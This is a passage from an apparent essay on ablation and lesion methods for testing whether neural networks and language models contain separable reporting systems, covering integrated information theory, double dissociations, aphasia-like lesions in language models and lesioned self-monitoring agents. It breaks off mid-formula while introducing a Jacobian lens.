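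Guessing between two equally likely answers gives 0.50. The cut network scores at that level on the other part's item but has lost nothing on its own item. The degraded network has lost the same amount on both items.

The "same or different" task, which corresponds to the Representational Integration Principle, separates the two lesions poorly. Both networks do badly, the cut one because half the information is missing and the degraded one because both halves are unreliable. Contradictions between the two readers don't separate the lesions much better. If the readers make independent errors, they disagree about a given picture in 50% of trials in the cut network and 42% in the degraded one.

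The gap between own-item and other-item accuracy is more informative, but it can also arise without a cut, because information about the other part's item usually passes through more steps. Suppose damage makes every step pass on the right value only 80% of the time. An item that goes through one step is right in 80% of trials. An item that goes through two steps is right when both succeed or both fail, which happens in 68% of trials (0.64 + 0.04), so general damage alone produces a 12-point gap. It could not easily produce the pattern in the "cut" row, though, because if own-item accuracy is 95% after one step, two such steps still give about 90%.

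Chance accuracy doesn't prove that no information crosses from B to A. Suppose A's reader answers correctly about B's picture whenever A's own picture is a cup, and wrongly whenever it is a ball. Its accuracy is 0.50, but anyone who knows A's picture can work out B's from the answer. The researcher therefore has to check the answers separately for each of A's items, and also test whether B's item can be recovered from A's internal activations. Detecting a small leak takes many trials. With 100 trials, scores from guessing typically vary by about five percentage points, enough to hide a true accuracy of 0.55.

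A lesion may also cut communication in only one direction. A's reader would then score 0.95 on both items, while B's reader would score 0.95 on one and 0.50 on the other. Averaging the two readers' scores would hide this difference.

Competence and the absence of crossing describe what each part can do. Each part's states must also be ordinary, because a part might keep giving the right answers through a hidden pathway, or the disconnection might have pushed it into a state that distorts its answers to untested questions.

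### Why a cut must break the joint distribution

The condition on ordinary states applies to each part separately. If the states of A and B match only because B receives information from A, cutting the connection ends the match, so the combinations of their states cannot also remain ordinary.

No replacement value can avoid this, because a value that kept B's state matched to A's would still carry the information that the cut was meant to remove.

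Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, picture a causal connection from X to Y as a wire. When the wire is cut, the open end still needs an input, and they propose random values drawn from X's usual distribution. They measure the strength of the connection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distributions before and after the cut. If X influences Y and nothing else connects them, this divergence equals their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If X and Y each take one of two equally likely values and always agree, the divergence is one bit. If they agree 90% of the time, it is 0.53 bits. It is zero only if X and Y were already independent.

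In their vaccine example, elderly people request the vaccine more often, and it also fails more often in them. Cutting the link between requesting the vaccine and getting it means giving out the same number of doses at random. The proportion of people vaccinated stays the same, but who gets a dose no longer depends on who asked for one.

The argument holds only if A informing B is the sole reason the two parts agree. If both receive the same picture from outside, they may still agree after a perfect cut, so the two pictures in the test have to vary independently.

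When the two pictures are independent, replacing A's message with one from a random donor trial also keeps the distribution of B's internal states exactly the same. B's state depends on its own picture and the message it receives from A. In the intact network, every message can arrive alongside either of B's pictures, so B still receives the same mixture of pictures and messages after the replacement. Using zeros or an average doesn't guarantee this, because A may never send such a message.

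When the two pictures are related, as the left and right halves of a photograph are, a random donor message may clash with B's own picture. The researcher could keep the combinations inside B ordinary by choosing donors from trials in which B had the same picture. But in the extreme case where A's picture is always the same as B's, every donor message matches the current one, so the cut changes nothing. Janzing and colleagues call this "ignoring" a connection rather than cutting it, and they show that it can make a strong influence look like none.

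If several wires run from A to B, the experimenter must again choose between shared and separate donors. Janzing and colleagues feed wires from different sources with independent values. They describe a unit that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. In normal operation its inputs always match, so it always outputs 0. A shared donor would leave that output unchanged. Independent values make it 1 half the time, which shows that the unit depended on the wires.

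The single donor seems better for a clean disconnection. The goal is to stop B from learning about A's current state without disturbing B. A unit that always outputs 0 already tells B nothing about A, but independent values would make that unit produce an output it never produced before. Using a single donor is consistent with the rule that Janzing and colleagues propose if one treats A as a single source that sends its whole output along one connection.

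A lesion that uses a donor message can meet all three conditions and still cause spoofing, because B's reader would be at chance about A's picture and B's states would all be ordinary, even though the inserted information is false. A message from a trial in which A received no picture might be better, if the network ordinarily encounters such trials. Each of B's states would then be one that occurs naturally, although states with an empty message would become more common.

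### How integrated information theory cuts a system

Integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness, has its own mathematical procedure for cutting a system. It holds that a system is conscious only if the whole constrains its own past and future states in a way that its separate parts could not. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) describes the current form of the procedure, which applies to units that each have a finite number of states and change in discrete steps.

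The starting point is a table of probabilities: for every state the system could be in, how likely is each possible next state? To test whether the system is one whole, the theorist divides its units into parts and cuts the inputs of each part, its outputs, or both. "Cutting" a connection means replacing what it carries with independent noise, in which every possible value is equally likely. If A's connection to B is cut and B is in state b, the probability of B's next state is

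p_cut(next B | b) = the average of p(next B | a, b) over all possible states a of A

Looking forward in time, the difference made by the cut is p × log₂(p / p_cut). Here p is the probability that the intact system gives to the next state it most strongly specifies, and p_cut is the probability of that state after the cut.

For example, suppose B copies A at every step, and A is now 1. In the intact system, B will certainly be 1 next, so p = 1. After the cut, B's input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so p_cut = ½ and the difference is 1 × log₂ 2 = 1. If B ignored A, p and p_cut would be equal and the difference would be zero.

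A full calculation does this for both causes and effects and keeps the smaller result. It then finds the division that makes the least difference relative to the number of connections it could affect. If some division makes no difference, the system is not a single whole. Among overlapping groups of units, only the one with the highest value counts as a conscious entity, which the theory calls a complex.

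The cuts are directional because Albantakis and colleagues hold that a part belongs to a system only if it can both affect the rest and be affected by it. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), a later revision of the measure, keeps this rule, so a one-way cut is enough to end unity in IIT. On Bayne's account, the same cut would be weaker evidence of disunity, because one reader would still have access to both items.

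### The dispute over the noise

IIT's noise is uniform, but the cuts that Janzing and colleagues propose use values in their usual proportions. If a component could output any whole number from 0 to 20 but in practice outputs only 9 or 11, uniform noise would supply a value it never produces 19 times out of 21.

Albantakis and colleagues justify uniform noise on the grounds that the theory aims to describe what a system is for itself. Observed frequencies depend on what an outside observer happened to record, while the table of probabilities covers everything the system could do. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, accept this part of the reasoning, arguing that a fundamental theory cannot use observed frequencies because the system might start behaving differently the moment a recording stops.

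But they also show that uniform noise often doesn't exist. For a quantity with no limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane, no distribution makes all values equally likely. *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* adds the practical problem that the calculation needs the transition probabilities from every possible state, and some states may never occur during observation. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, note that nobody has carried out the full procedure on a realistic model of any physical system.

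*Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* proposes using observed frequencies instead of uniform noise. This makes the calculation possible for recorded data, including continuous quantities. But Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, point out that it changes the question from what could have led to the system's present state, which concerns its mechanism, to what usually leads to it, which concerns its dynamics.

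Observed frequencies are the better choice for a clean disconnection, because the question is whether each part goes on working as it usually does. Uniform noise makes sense in IIT because the cut is a calculation that extends only one step ahead, and the system never has to run with the noise in place. In an ablated transformer, every later layer has to process the replacement value. One could define uniform noise for a network, since a computer stores each activation with a limited number of digits, but the noise would depend on the number format and would consist mostly of values the network never produces.

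*Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) uses a mean-field approximation, which replaces the many separate influences on a unit with their average. Under this approximation, uniform noise has the same effect as an input of zero, or as removing the connection, because the noise averages zero. This equivalence doesn't justify zero ablation of a component whose usual output is around 10.

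### Three conclusions to keep apart

After a successful cut, one might conclude that the intact system was a single system, that it has separable parts, and that the lesioned system is two systems. The three conditions for a clean disconnection support the conclusion that the parts are separable, because if A and B each keep their competence and their ordinary states without the other, each can work alone.

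The claim that the intact system was one subject needs separate evidence. Two people who describe their pictures to each other over the telephone could also score 0.95 on both items, even though they were never one subject. If the line were cut, each would still score 0.95 on their own item but fall to 0.50 on the other's. High accuracy on the other's item therefore shows communication. Extensive communication may be necessary for unity, but nobody has shown that it is sufficient.

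Under IIT, even an undamaged brain could contain more than one subject. *Consciousness*, a 2015 overview of the theory, suggests that a major complex, which supports everyday experience, may coexist with one or more minor ones. IIT also requires every part of a unified system to be able to influence every other part, at least indirectly. While a transformer processes a fixed text, later layers never influence earlier ones, so a diagram of that process would fail this test even with no connections cut.

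The fact that parts can be separated also doesn't show that they were separate subjects all along. *An information integration theory of consciousness*, an early statement of IIT, illustrates this with a simplified model of split-brain surgery. Two similar groups of units, representing the hemispheres, form one main complex through the connections between them. Cutting those connections replaces the main complex with two smaller ones. In the theory's current form, neither half counts as conscious on its own while the whole has more integrated information, so the cut would create two subjects where there had been one. Someone who rejects that rule could say that both subjects existed before the cut.

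In the same model, the lesion may not leave simply two systems. A third, much weaker complex remains because both hemispheres still receive input from a shared unit beneath them. de Haan and colleagues likewise expect that some measures of unity in split-brain patients might indicate one consciousness while others do not. Schwitzgebel describes another possibility for AI systems, in which the sight of trees is unified with a feeling of damp, and the damp with a memory, but the trees are not unified with the memory. Detecting this arrangement would require a test with at least three items that examines every pair.

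According to IIT, a software ablation may also disconnect the wrong thing. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a simple computer that perfectly simulates another system, and concludes that the two can behave identically without having the same experience. In IIT, experience depends on the machine's physical causal structure. Overwriting activations changes the simulated network but leaves the chip's circuits connected as before, so dividing the network need not divide anything that IIT would count as a subject.

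Theories that tie consciousness to the computation itself avoid this problem, but they still face a difficulty that Bayne compares to walking a tightrope. To show that there are two subjects, one needs enough separation between the states to suggest that they are not unified, but also evidence that both are conscious. That evidence is often that the states are widely available for thought and action. A lesion that isolates a state more thoroughly therefore strengthens the case that it is not unified with the rest but weakens the case that it is conscious at all.

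## How damage to one reporting system can look like two

A lesion that leaves every connection in a network working can still produce the two signs that most readily suggest a divided system: failing to combine two items that the system can report separately, and giving contradictory answers about the same item. A single reporting system will show both signs if it makes more mistakes than before.

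### Two pictures, two answers

Suppose a system sees two pictures, each equally likely to show a cup or a ball. When intact, it identifies each one correctly in 95% of trials. If its errors are independent, it gets both right in 0.95 × 0.95 of trials, or about 90%. A lesion lowers its accuracy to 70% on each picture, so it gets both right in 0.7 × 0.7 of trials, or 49%. A researcher who measured only the joint score might conclude that the system could no longer combine information from the two pictures, even though the lesion only reduced its accuracy on each one.

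The illusion gets stronger with more pictures. The same lesion lowers the score by 25 percentage points with one picture, 41 with two, and 61 with five (from 77% to 17%).

A clean disconnection gives almost the same joint score as general damage. A reporting system cut off from one picture still identifies the other in 95% of trials but has to guess the missing one, so it gets both right in 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5% of trials. Telling this from the 49% after general damage would take thousands of trials. The separate scores for each picture differ clearly. In the earlier table, they are 95% and 50% after the disconnection, and 70% and 70% after general damage.

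The joint score is more useful when compared with the product of the separate scores. If a system scored 95% on each picture, independent mistakes would give it about 90% on the pair, so they could not explain a score of 50%. But a shortfall can arise without a cut. If damage leaves the system able to process only one picture at a time, its errors will tend to fall on different trials. With 70% accuracy on each picture, it would get both right in only 40% of trials if it never missed both, and in 70% if it always missed both together.

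Contradictions are just as ambiguous. Suppose the researcher asks the same yes-or-no question about one picture in two different ways, and the two answers are right with probabilities p and q. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, so with independent errors the rate of disagreement is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If one damaged reporting system is right 70% of the time, its two answers would contradict each other in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of trials. For a cut pair in which one side is right 95% of the time and the other guesses, the rate would be 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 50%. Even in the intact system, where both answers are right 95% of the time, they would contradict each other in 9.5% of trials.

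An experimenter would need about 300 trials to have a good chance of telling 42% from 50%, and heavier damage shrinks that difference. At 60% accuracy, the single system's two answers contradict each other in 48% of trials. When one answer is a pure guess, the rate is 50%, however accurate the other is.

The independence of errors is also assumed for convenience, and real errors may be correlated. Two answers from the same damaged activations will often share a mistake, which lowers the rate of contradiction. If a change of wording makes the system fail on different trials, the rate rises. At 70% accuracy, the contradiction rate can be anywhere from 0 to 60%, so one system can contradict itself more often than a cut pair does.

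### A confident report about the donor

The mistakes in these examples come from missing or unreliable information. Resample ablation adds another risk because it gives the reporting system coherent information about a different input.

Suppose a picture shows either a cup or a dog, and two routes carry information about it to one reporting system. Each message on its own favours the right answer by odds of 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. The system combines the messages by multiplying their odds, but the form of the question affects how much each message counts. If o₁ and o₂ are the odds of "cup" according to the two messages, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights, the combined odds are

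o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂

The weights are 1.5 and 0.5 when the system answers in words, and 0.5 and 1.5 when it selects an object from a row. This shift is plausible in a transformer because the words of a question help determine which earlier tokens the attention heads read from.

The picture shows a cup. The researcher leaves the first route alone and either neutralises the second message, so that it favours neither answer, or replaces it with the message from a donor picture of a dog.

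| Second message | Answer in words | Selection from a row |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Cup, 99.7% | Cup, 99.7% |
| Neutral | Cup, 99% | Cup, 81% |
| From a dog picture | Cup, 95% | Dog, 95% |

With the donor message, the system writes "cup" and selects the dog, and it is highly confident both times. There is still only one reporting system, and it combines evidence exactly as it did before the lesion. It always weighted the messages differently for the two questions, but nobody could have noticed while the messages agreed. Now that they disagree, an observer could easily mistake the system for two subjects, one that saw a cup and one that saw a dog.

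Over many trials, the scores would also match those of a clean disconnection. If the donor is equally likely to show either object, the answers in words stay 95% accurate and the selections fall to 50%, because they now follow an unrelated picture. Scoring the selections against the donor picture would show 95% accuracy. That would identify the contradiction as spoofing, but it would not settle how many reporting systems there are, because a separate system could follow the donor too.

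The neutral message causes no contradiction in this example because the system can fall back on the first route for both questions. A real network may have no neutral value, and then any replacement could create the same kind of conflict between the two messages.

### Harder tasks fail first

Two ways of reporting can also give different results because one is harder. Suppose a lesioned system identifies the object in half of all trials and guesses in the rest. If it has to choose between two objects, it scores 75%, because half of its guesses are right. If it has to name the object from a list of 100 words, it scores 50.5%. In about a quarter of all trials it selects the right object but gives the wrong name, while the reverse happens about once in 400 trials. The system appears to see the object but to have lost the connection to speech, even though both tasks use the same damaged information.

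Neuropsychologists met this problem long ago and looked for patients with the opposite pattern. If one patient can do task 1 but not task 2, and another shows the reverse, difficulty alone seems unable to explain both. This is called a double dissociation, and many researchers have treated it as evidence that separate modules handle the two tasks. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives a well-known example from reading. One patient read all regular words and made-up words correctly but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint". Another read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones.

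Some double dissociations still come from a single system. Two tasks might depend on the same resource in different ways, so that a patient with light damage scores 90% on the first and 70% on the second, while a patient with heavy damage scores 20% and 50%. Each patient's better task is different, but the patient with light damage outscores the other on both. Bullinaria credits the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice with the warning that such a "resource artefact" is no evidence for separate modules.

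Bullinaria used small simulated networks to study what makes an item fragile. One had 10 inputs, 100 hidden units (units between the input and the output) and 10 outputs. It learned 200 items that followed one of two rules and 20 that followed none. Half of each kind appeared in training 20 times as often as the other half. The network learned the regular and frequent items first and lost them last when he removed connections.

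Training a network on one item also changes the weights it uses for others. In one reading model, training on "dint" improved the pronunciation of "tint", while training on "pint" made it worse. Regular items reinforce each other and end up far from the threshold at which the network would make an error. Irregular items end up closer to it, so less damage is enough to cause errors on them. If a network was trained more often on one kind of report than another, general damage may remove one long before the other.

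Network size matters too. Early simulations produced double dissociations in networks with only a few units, and Bullinaria argues that most of these were artefacts. With 30 hidden units, a single unit's contribution to an output was often larger than the sum of all the contributions, so removing it could shift performance in either direction. With 100 units this rarely happened. As he made the networks larger, apparent double dissociations turned into single ones, with the regular items always more robust. He estimates that a simulation may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units to avoid these artefacts.

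A large network with no separate parts can produce a strong double dissociation if two influences oppose each other. Bullinaria made irregular items about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, which roughly balanced the advantage of being regular. Light damage then removed mostly regular items, and heavy damage removed mostly irregular ones. He could therefore get opposite deficits from one network by choosing the amount and kind of damage. He points out that natural languages contain a similar balance, because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

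Selecting striking cases can also make one system look like two. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route and a single mechanism, in which apparent double dissociations were the tails of a bell curve. If a researcher makes 1,000 random lesions and the difference between two task scores follows such a curve, the difference will be more than two standard deviations above the average for about 23 lesions and more than two below it for about 23 others. Reporting only the most extreme lesion from each end would suggest two modules, even though the full set of results forms a single distribution.

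### Opposite deficits from shared pathways

In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) found a double dissociation that depended on the location of the damage as well as its amount. Deep dyslexia is a reading disorder, caused by brain damage, in which people replace words with others of similar meaning, such as "ocean" for "river". Most of these patients read concrete words better than abstract ones, but one known patient showed the reverse, reading 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones. This contrast suggested that the brain keeps the meanings of concrete and abstract words in separate places.

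Plaut and Shallice trained a network to go from a word's spelling to its meaning and then to its pronunciation. It learned 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, and each concrete word had more features of meaning than the abstract words did. A direct pathway turned the spelling into a first version of the meaning. A second, "clean-up" pathway ran from the meaning units to another group of units and back, pulling a rough pattern towards the exact meaning of a word the network had learned.

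They removed different proportions of the connections at each location, with 50 random lesions for every combination. The table gives four of the results.

| Connections damaged | Share removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, first stage | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Direct, second stage | 10% | 54.8% | 26.6% |
| Into the clean-up units | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |
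| Out of the clean-up units | 70% | 12.2% | 21.6% |

Concrete words have enough features to make good use of the clean-up pathway, so they survive damage to the direct pathway. Abstract words get less help from the clean-up pathway and are less affected when it fails. Moderate damage to the clean-up pathway did not change which kind of word the network read better.

The two pathways are physically separate, so the double dissociation occurs in a network that does have distinct parts. But the network has no module for either concrete or abstract words, since both pathways help with both. *Commentary on Thomas* notes that researchers using standard neuropsychological reasoning would have inferred those two modules. Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly about how to use the word "module", and he would rather researchers avoided it. Someone interpreting conflicting reports would make the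 same mistake if they saw opposite deficits in two kinds of answer and assigned each kind to its own subject.

Their networks also show how one lesion can look like two. Some patients make a visual error followed by an error of meaning, such as reading "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony". In the simulations, a single lesion between spelling and meaning produced this kind of error, even though it seems to require two impairments. Given "plan", the damaged network arrived at something close to the meaning of "flan", and the undamaged output stage turned that slightly inaccurate meaning into "tart".

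A lesion can also make a network's report differ from what it has computed internally. In one of the networks, Plaut and Shallice counted a misread word as understood if the pattern of meaning still matched that word better than any other. By this measure, 46.1% of misread words counted as understood after damage before the meaning stage, and 81.2% after damage within that stage. After damage to the output stage, all of them would have counted as understood, because nothing flowed back from the output to the meaning. A second test that read the meaning directly would therefore contradict the spoken answer, even though the network is a single chain from spelling to sound.

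Double dissociations can still be useful evidence. Chater concludes that researchers cannot infer cognitive structure from a double dissociation as a general rule, and that they have to judge each case alongside other evidence.

### The amount and the pattern of impairment

The same questions have returned with language models. One of the lesioned models that Roll and colleagues studied was a small model with damaged weights in its first attention layer. It described a scene of a boy pushing a girl, praised its own description, and then apologised that it could not fulfil the request. Read on its own, the text could be a conversation between two speakers, but a single model produced all of it.

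Roll and colleagues used their 112,426 outputs, from five models with about one billion weights each, to test whether lesions in different places differ only in how much damage they cause or also in what kind. The amount was similar, with at least one symptom of aphasia appearing in 59.4% of outputs after damage to feed-forward layers and in 56.8% after damage to attention layers.

The distance between the symptom patterns of attention and feed-forward lesions was 3.73 percentage points, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences in the rates of 21 symptoms. It was still 3.21 points after removing the difference in the overall number of symptoms. Zeroing a whole weight matrix instead of part of it raised the distance to 8.05 points. Feed-forward lesions led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention lesions did relatively more harm to fluency and word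 form. The feed-forward lesions therefore differed from the attention lesions in kind and were not simply stronger.

The difference is real but small, about the size of the typical change from one level of damage to the next (3.68 points). Roll and colleagues tried to tell from a single lesion's symptoms whether it was in an attention or a feed-forward layer. They were right about 55% of the time in held-out models, compared with 50% for guessing. The pattern emerges from thousands of outputs, so a researcher could not use it to diagnose the damage from one strange transcript.

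They also matched 96 pairs of lesions in two models by how much each disturbed the next-word predictions and the final internal state. The symptom patterns within a pair still differed by a median of 27.2 points, but much of that could be noise, because each comparison used only two lesions and 20 prompts. In a smaller check with ten symptoms, lesions to the same component with different random sets of weights differed by an average of 13.5 points, compared with 17.3 for lesions to different types of component.

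Many of the symptoms were present before any lesion, so anyone who scored only the lesioned models would have wrongly blamed the lesions for them. On prompts that asked for a longer answer, repetition, stock phrases and off-topic text averaged 33.4% in the lesioned models and 32.3% in the intact ones. The rate for symptoms of meaning was 4.3% in the lesioned models and 4.4% in the intact ones. In the main experiment, the models always output the most probable next token, which encourages loops.

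The models' symptoms also did not form the clusters that doctors recognise. In texts that speech specialists had rated, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three pairs did in the models. Fifty of the 306 human samples fitted the template of a classical syndrome, and none of the 255 model samples did.

### A weak test of the replacement value

Roll and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with averages in place of zeros and describe the findings as highly similar. This control was much narrower than the main study. It covered one model, four of the seven types of weight matrix and four layers. It compared simple text features and changes in next-word predictions but did not score any symptoms.

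The control also averaged weights rather than activations. Positive and negative weights nearly cancel, so the average over a whole matrix was almost zero. The replacement values had only 0.2% of the overall size of the weights they replaced, so it would have been surprising if they had behaved very differently from zeros. A component's average activation can be far from zero even when its average weight is close to zero, as the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B show, and this control would not restore that average activation.

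Even the tiny change from zeros to the overall average shifted the text by 1.37 units on the scale of text features, more than the 1.16 units between attention and feed-forward lesions. Using row or column averages of the matrix changed the text even more, and the contrast between attention and feed-forward lesions then only loosely resembled the original. The control is decent evidence that zeros were not the only cause of the disturbance's size, but it gives little reason to trust the detailed pattern of symptoms.

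### Noise against zeroing in picture naming

A different kind of damage can produce a different syndrome in the same model. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave a standard naming test to LLaVA 1.6, a model with about 13 billion weights that accepts pictures. They damaged one layer at a time by multiplying some of its weights by 1 plus a random number. The random numbers had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2.0, so even at the mildest setting about 18% of the affected weights changed sign.

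They sorted the answers into seven categories, such as correct names, related words, invented words and no answer, and looked for a lesion that reproduced each patient's mix of categories. In an early comparison with 81 patients, they also tried two procedures that set weights to zero, which they call "ablation" and "zero".

| Damage to the weights | Patients matched in all seven categories | Patients matched in at least six |
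|---|---|---|
| Noise | 36.5% | 80.7% |
| Ablation | 26.5% | 56.2% |
| Zero | 6.7% | 54.2% |

Yang and colleagues prefer noise because it produces a graded range of errors, while zeroing tends towards extremes. They describe both zeroing procedures as completely silencing the chosen units, yet the two procedures' exact-match rates differ by 20 points, twice the gap between noise and the better of the two. The procedures also had different numbers of random repetitions. The table is therefore good evidence that the mix of symptoms depends on the damage method, but it does little to show why.

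In the main study of 278 patients, a noise lesion matched at least six categories for 97.8% of patients and all seven for 79.5%. Each patient's match was the best of 200,000 attempts, made up of 50 random repetitions of each of 4,000 combinations of layer, extent and strength. To check whether the breadth of the search alone could explain this, the researchers drew only five lesions at random and found a match in six categories for 34.9% of patients. Artificial profiles that kept the frequency of each category but scrambled the relations between them matched 25.8%. The lesions capture something about which errors go together, but most of the high match rate comes from having so many profiles to choose from.

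A patient and a model can also have similar error totals while failing on different pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared 88 patients with LLaVA picture by picture, using about 37 million naming attempts. For six of eight categories, the pictures that gave patients trouble tended to give the model trouble too, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The correlations were close to zero for the other two categories, real words that merely sounded like the target and invented words unlike it.

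They attribute the gap to the model's lack of a stage that assembles the sounds of a word. The six positive correlations could simply reflect that some pictures are hard for anyone. A word close in meaning to many others is easy to confuse in both a brain and a language model, so the order of difficulty can match even if the mechanisms differ. The earlier study also notes that matching outputs do not imply matching mechanisms.

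### Syndromes that a search can find

Some experimenters set out to find a particular syndrome. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) zeroed one unit at a time to find those that mattered for particular grammar rules, and reported deficits resembling clinical types of aphasia. The wider comparison by Roll and colleagues gives reason to doubt the extent of these resemblances.

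*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem of general breakdown with a classifier that has five categories: healthy speech, three groups of aphasia, and "model scrambles", such as loops and stray brackets, that no patient produces. The classifier correctly labeled 83.3% of held-out transcripts. The researchers then ranked attention heads by how much zeroing each one made a model's story resemble a chosen type of aphasia. They zeroed the heads together until the classifier gave that type a probability above 50%, then restored any they didn't need.

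This worked in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type, and the other four produced scrambles. A more aggressive search for a high classifier score worked in only 23 combinations and produced scrambles in 12. Human experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90% of the lesioned answers, so the resemblance was not just an artifact of the classifier.

Separating aphasia-like text from scrambles is an improvement on calling every strange output a syndrome. But the procedure chose lesions because their output looked right, so that output isn't independent evidence of what the lesions did inside the model. The sets of heads for different types also overlapped considerably. For the Cinderella task, the researchers kept a lesioned model's story only if the model still answered "yes" when asked whether it knew the tale. Answering "yes" is far easier than telling a story, so a "yes" followed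 by an incoherent story may not mean that the model's knowledge was intact and only its speech was damaged.

### From a pattern to a number of systems

A distinctive pattern of deficits can rule out uniform damage. In the clearest case, Han and colleagues lesioned language neurons, which lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Lesions to neurons for physical reasoning spared grammar, so task difficulty alone is a poor explanation. The models evidently use partly different mechanisms for the two abilities.

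A model can use different machinery for different abilities and still have one reporting system. A scratched lens and a faulty sensor spoil photographs in different ways, but each camera still takes one photograph. Similarly, a model that reasons correctly in broken grammar still gives one account of its input. A researcher can use the pattern of errors to identify which part of the process failed. To show that there are two reporting systems, a researcher would need to find that one set of answers accurately follows one source of information, that another set follows a different source, and that neither system has access to the source the other uses.

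## Experiments that lesioned reporting and self-monitoring in AI systems

Some experimenters have aimed lesions at the parts of a system that produce its answers about itself, such as how sure it is or what it is thinking about. These lesions are more relevant to divided reports than general damage to language is, because they can make what a system says differ from what it does.

### An agent without its self-model

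The agents in Phua's *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* are small programs that move around a simulated grid. On each trial, one of two cues appears briefly, partly hidden by noise, and the agent shows which one it detected by moving to one of two zones. On half the trials, it also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. A value above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the agent was right and loses one if it was wrong. A lower value counts as no bet.

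The agent stores what it has seen in a workspace of four slots. Its self-model takes in 89 numbers, including a summary of the workspace and the scores for the agent's possible actions, and condenses them into a signal that varies along only about two dimensions. The confidence output receives only this signal. Phua trained the confidence output directly on whether the agent's decisions were correct.

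Phua trained 20 such agents from different random starting points, then tested each with its self-model intact and with the self-model's output set to zero.

| Measure | Intact | Self-model zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying the cue | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| How well confidence tracks correctness | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Phua compares this to blindsight, since the lesioned agents still act on the cue but their confidence no longer tracks whether they are right. The comparison fits only partly, because people with blindsight say they saw nothing, while the lesioned agents output a confidence of about 0.54 on every trial. That is above the betting threshold, so an agent would always bet, and at 88.2% accuracy it would win about 0.76 points per bet.

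### Why the score is exactly one half

The measure in the second row is the type-2 AUROC, the area under a curve that relates confidence to correctness. It has a simple meaning. Pick one trial that the agent got right and one that it got wrong, both at random. The score is the probability that the agent was more confident on the trial it got right, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

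Suppose an agent's confidence was 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on three trials it got right, and 0.7 and 0.3 on two it got wrong. Pairing each right trial with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right trial has the higher confidence in five of them, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. If the confidence is 0.54 on all five trials, every pair is a tie and the score is ½.

The confidence had to be constant after the lesion because its only input was the same string of zeros on every trial. All 20 agents therefore scored exactly 0.50. Any constant confidence, whether 0.54 or 0.99, would give the same score.

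The wiring also explains why accuracy was spared. Phua used agents here whose actions depend directly on the workspace, so zeroing the self-model could not affect their decisions. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is probably chance variation between test runs. In another version of the agent, actions do pass through the self-model, so the same lesion would probably harm both measures. The main result was predictable from the wiring diagram, and only the intact score of 0.92 depended on what the agents had learned.

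### Noise, shuffling and the missing second half

Zeroing the self-model's signal might have disabled the confidence output by switching off its input, so Phua also replaced the signal with noise and with permuted values. Both replacements brought the score to about 0.50, so the confidence output evidently needs the signal from the current trial, not just any active input.

If the permutation exchanged signals between trials, it was a form of resample ablation. The confidence output would then receive ordinary values and produce ordinary-looking judgements, but about the wrong trials. An agent might report high confidence in a mistake because the signal came from an earlier success. The score can't distinguish this from the flat confidence under zero ablation, since confidence is unrelated to correctness in both cases. We would need the individual judgements to tell whether the lesion had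 removed the agent's self-assessment or replaced it with one from another trial.

The score is also a poor guide to where the damage is. When Phua disabled the workspace but left the self-model in place, the same agents' score fell from 0.86 to 0.49. Disabling the workspace therefore produces almost the same score as disabling the self-model. One agent scored about 0.5 with no lesion, apparently because its workspace held no information about whether it was right.

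Phua calls the main result a double dissociation, but it is a single dissociation, because Phua reports no lesion that impaired accuracy and spared confidence. Damaging only the action pathway might have that effect, but the wiring would guarantee much of that result too.

Phua's experiment bears on loss of report, not on a split between reporters. Zeroing cuts the connection between a workspace that holds the information and an output that should describe it. But this is not a clean disconnection, because the confidence output then has nothing to report on. It has no second source for its answers, and giving the same answer on every trial can't amount to a rival account.

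### Finding the words a model is ready to say

Phua designed the self-model and decided what would read it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for something comparable in models that nobody had built to contain it. They mainly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for internal states that would make a model say a particular word if the occasion arose. If the residual stream at some layer moved slightly in a given direction, how would the stream at the final layer change, at this token and at later ones? A Jacobian is a table of such rates of change. The lens for layer ℓ is an average of them:

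J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

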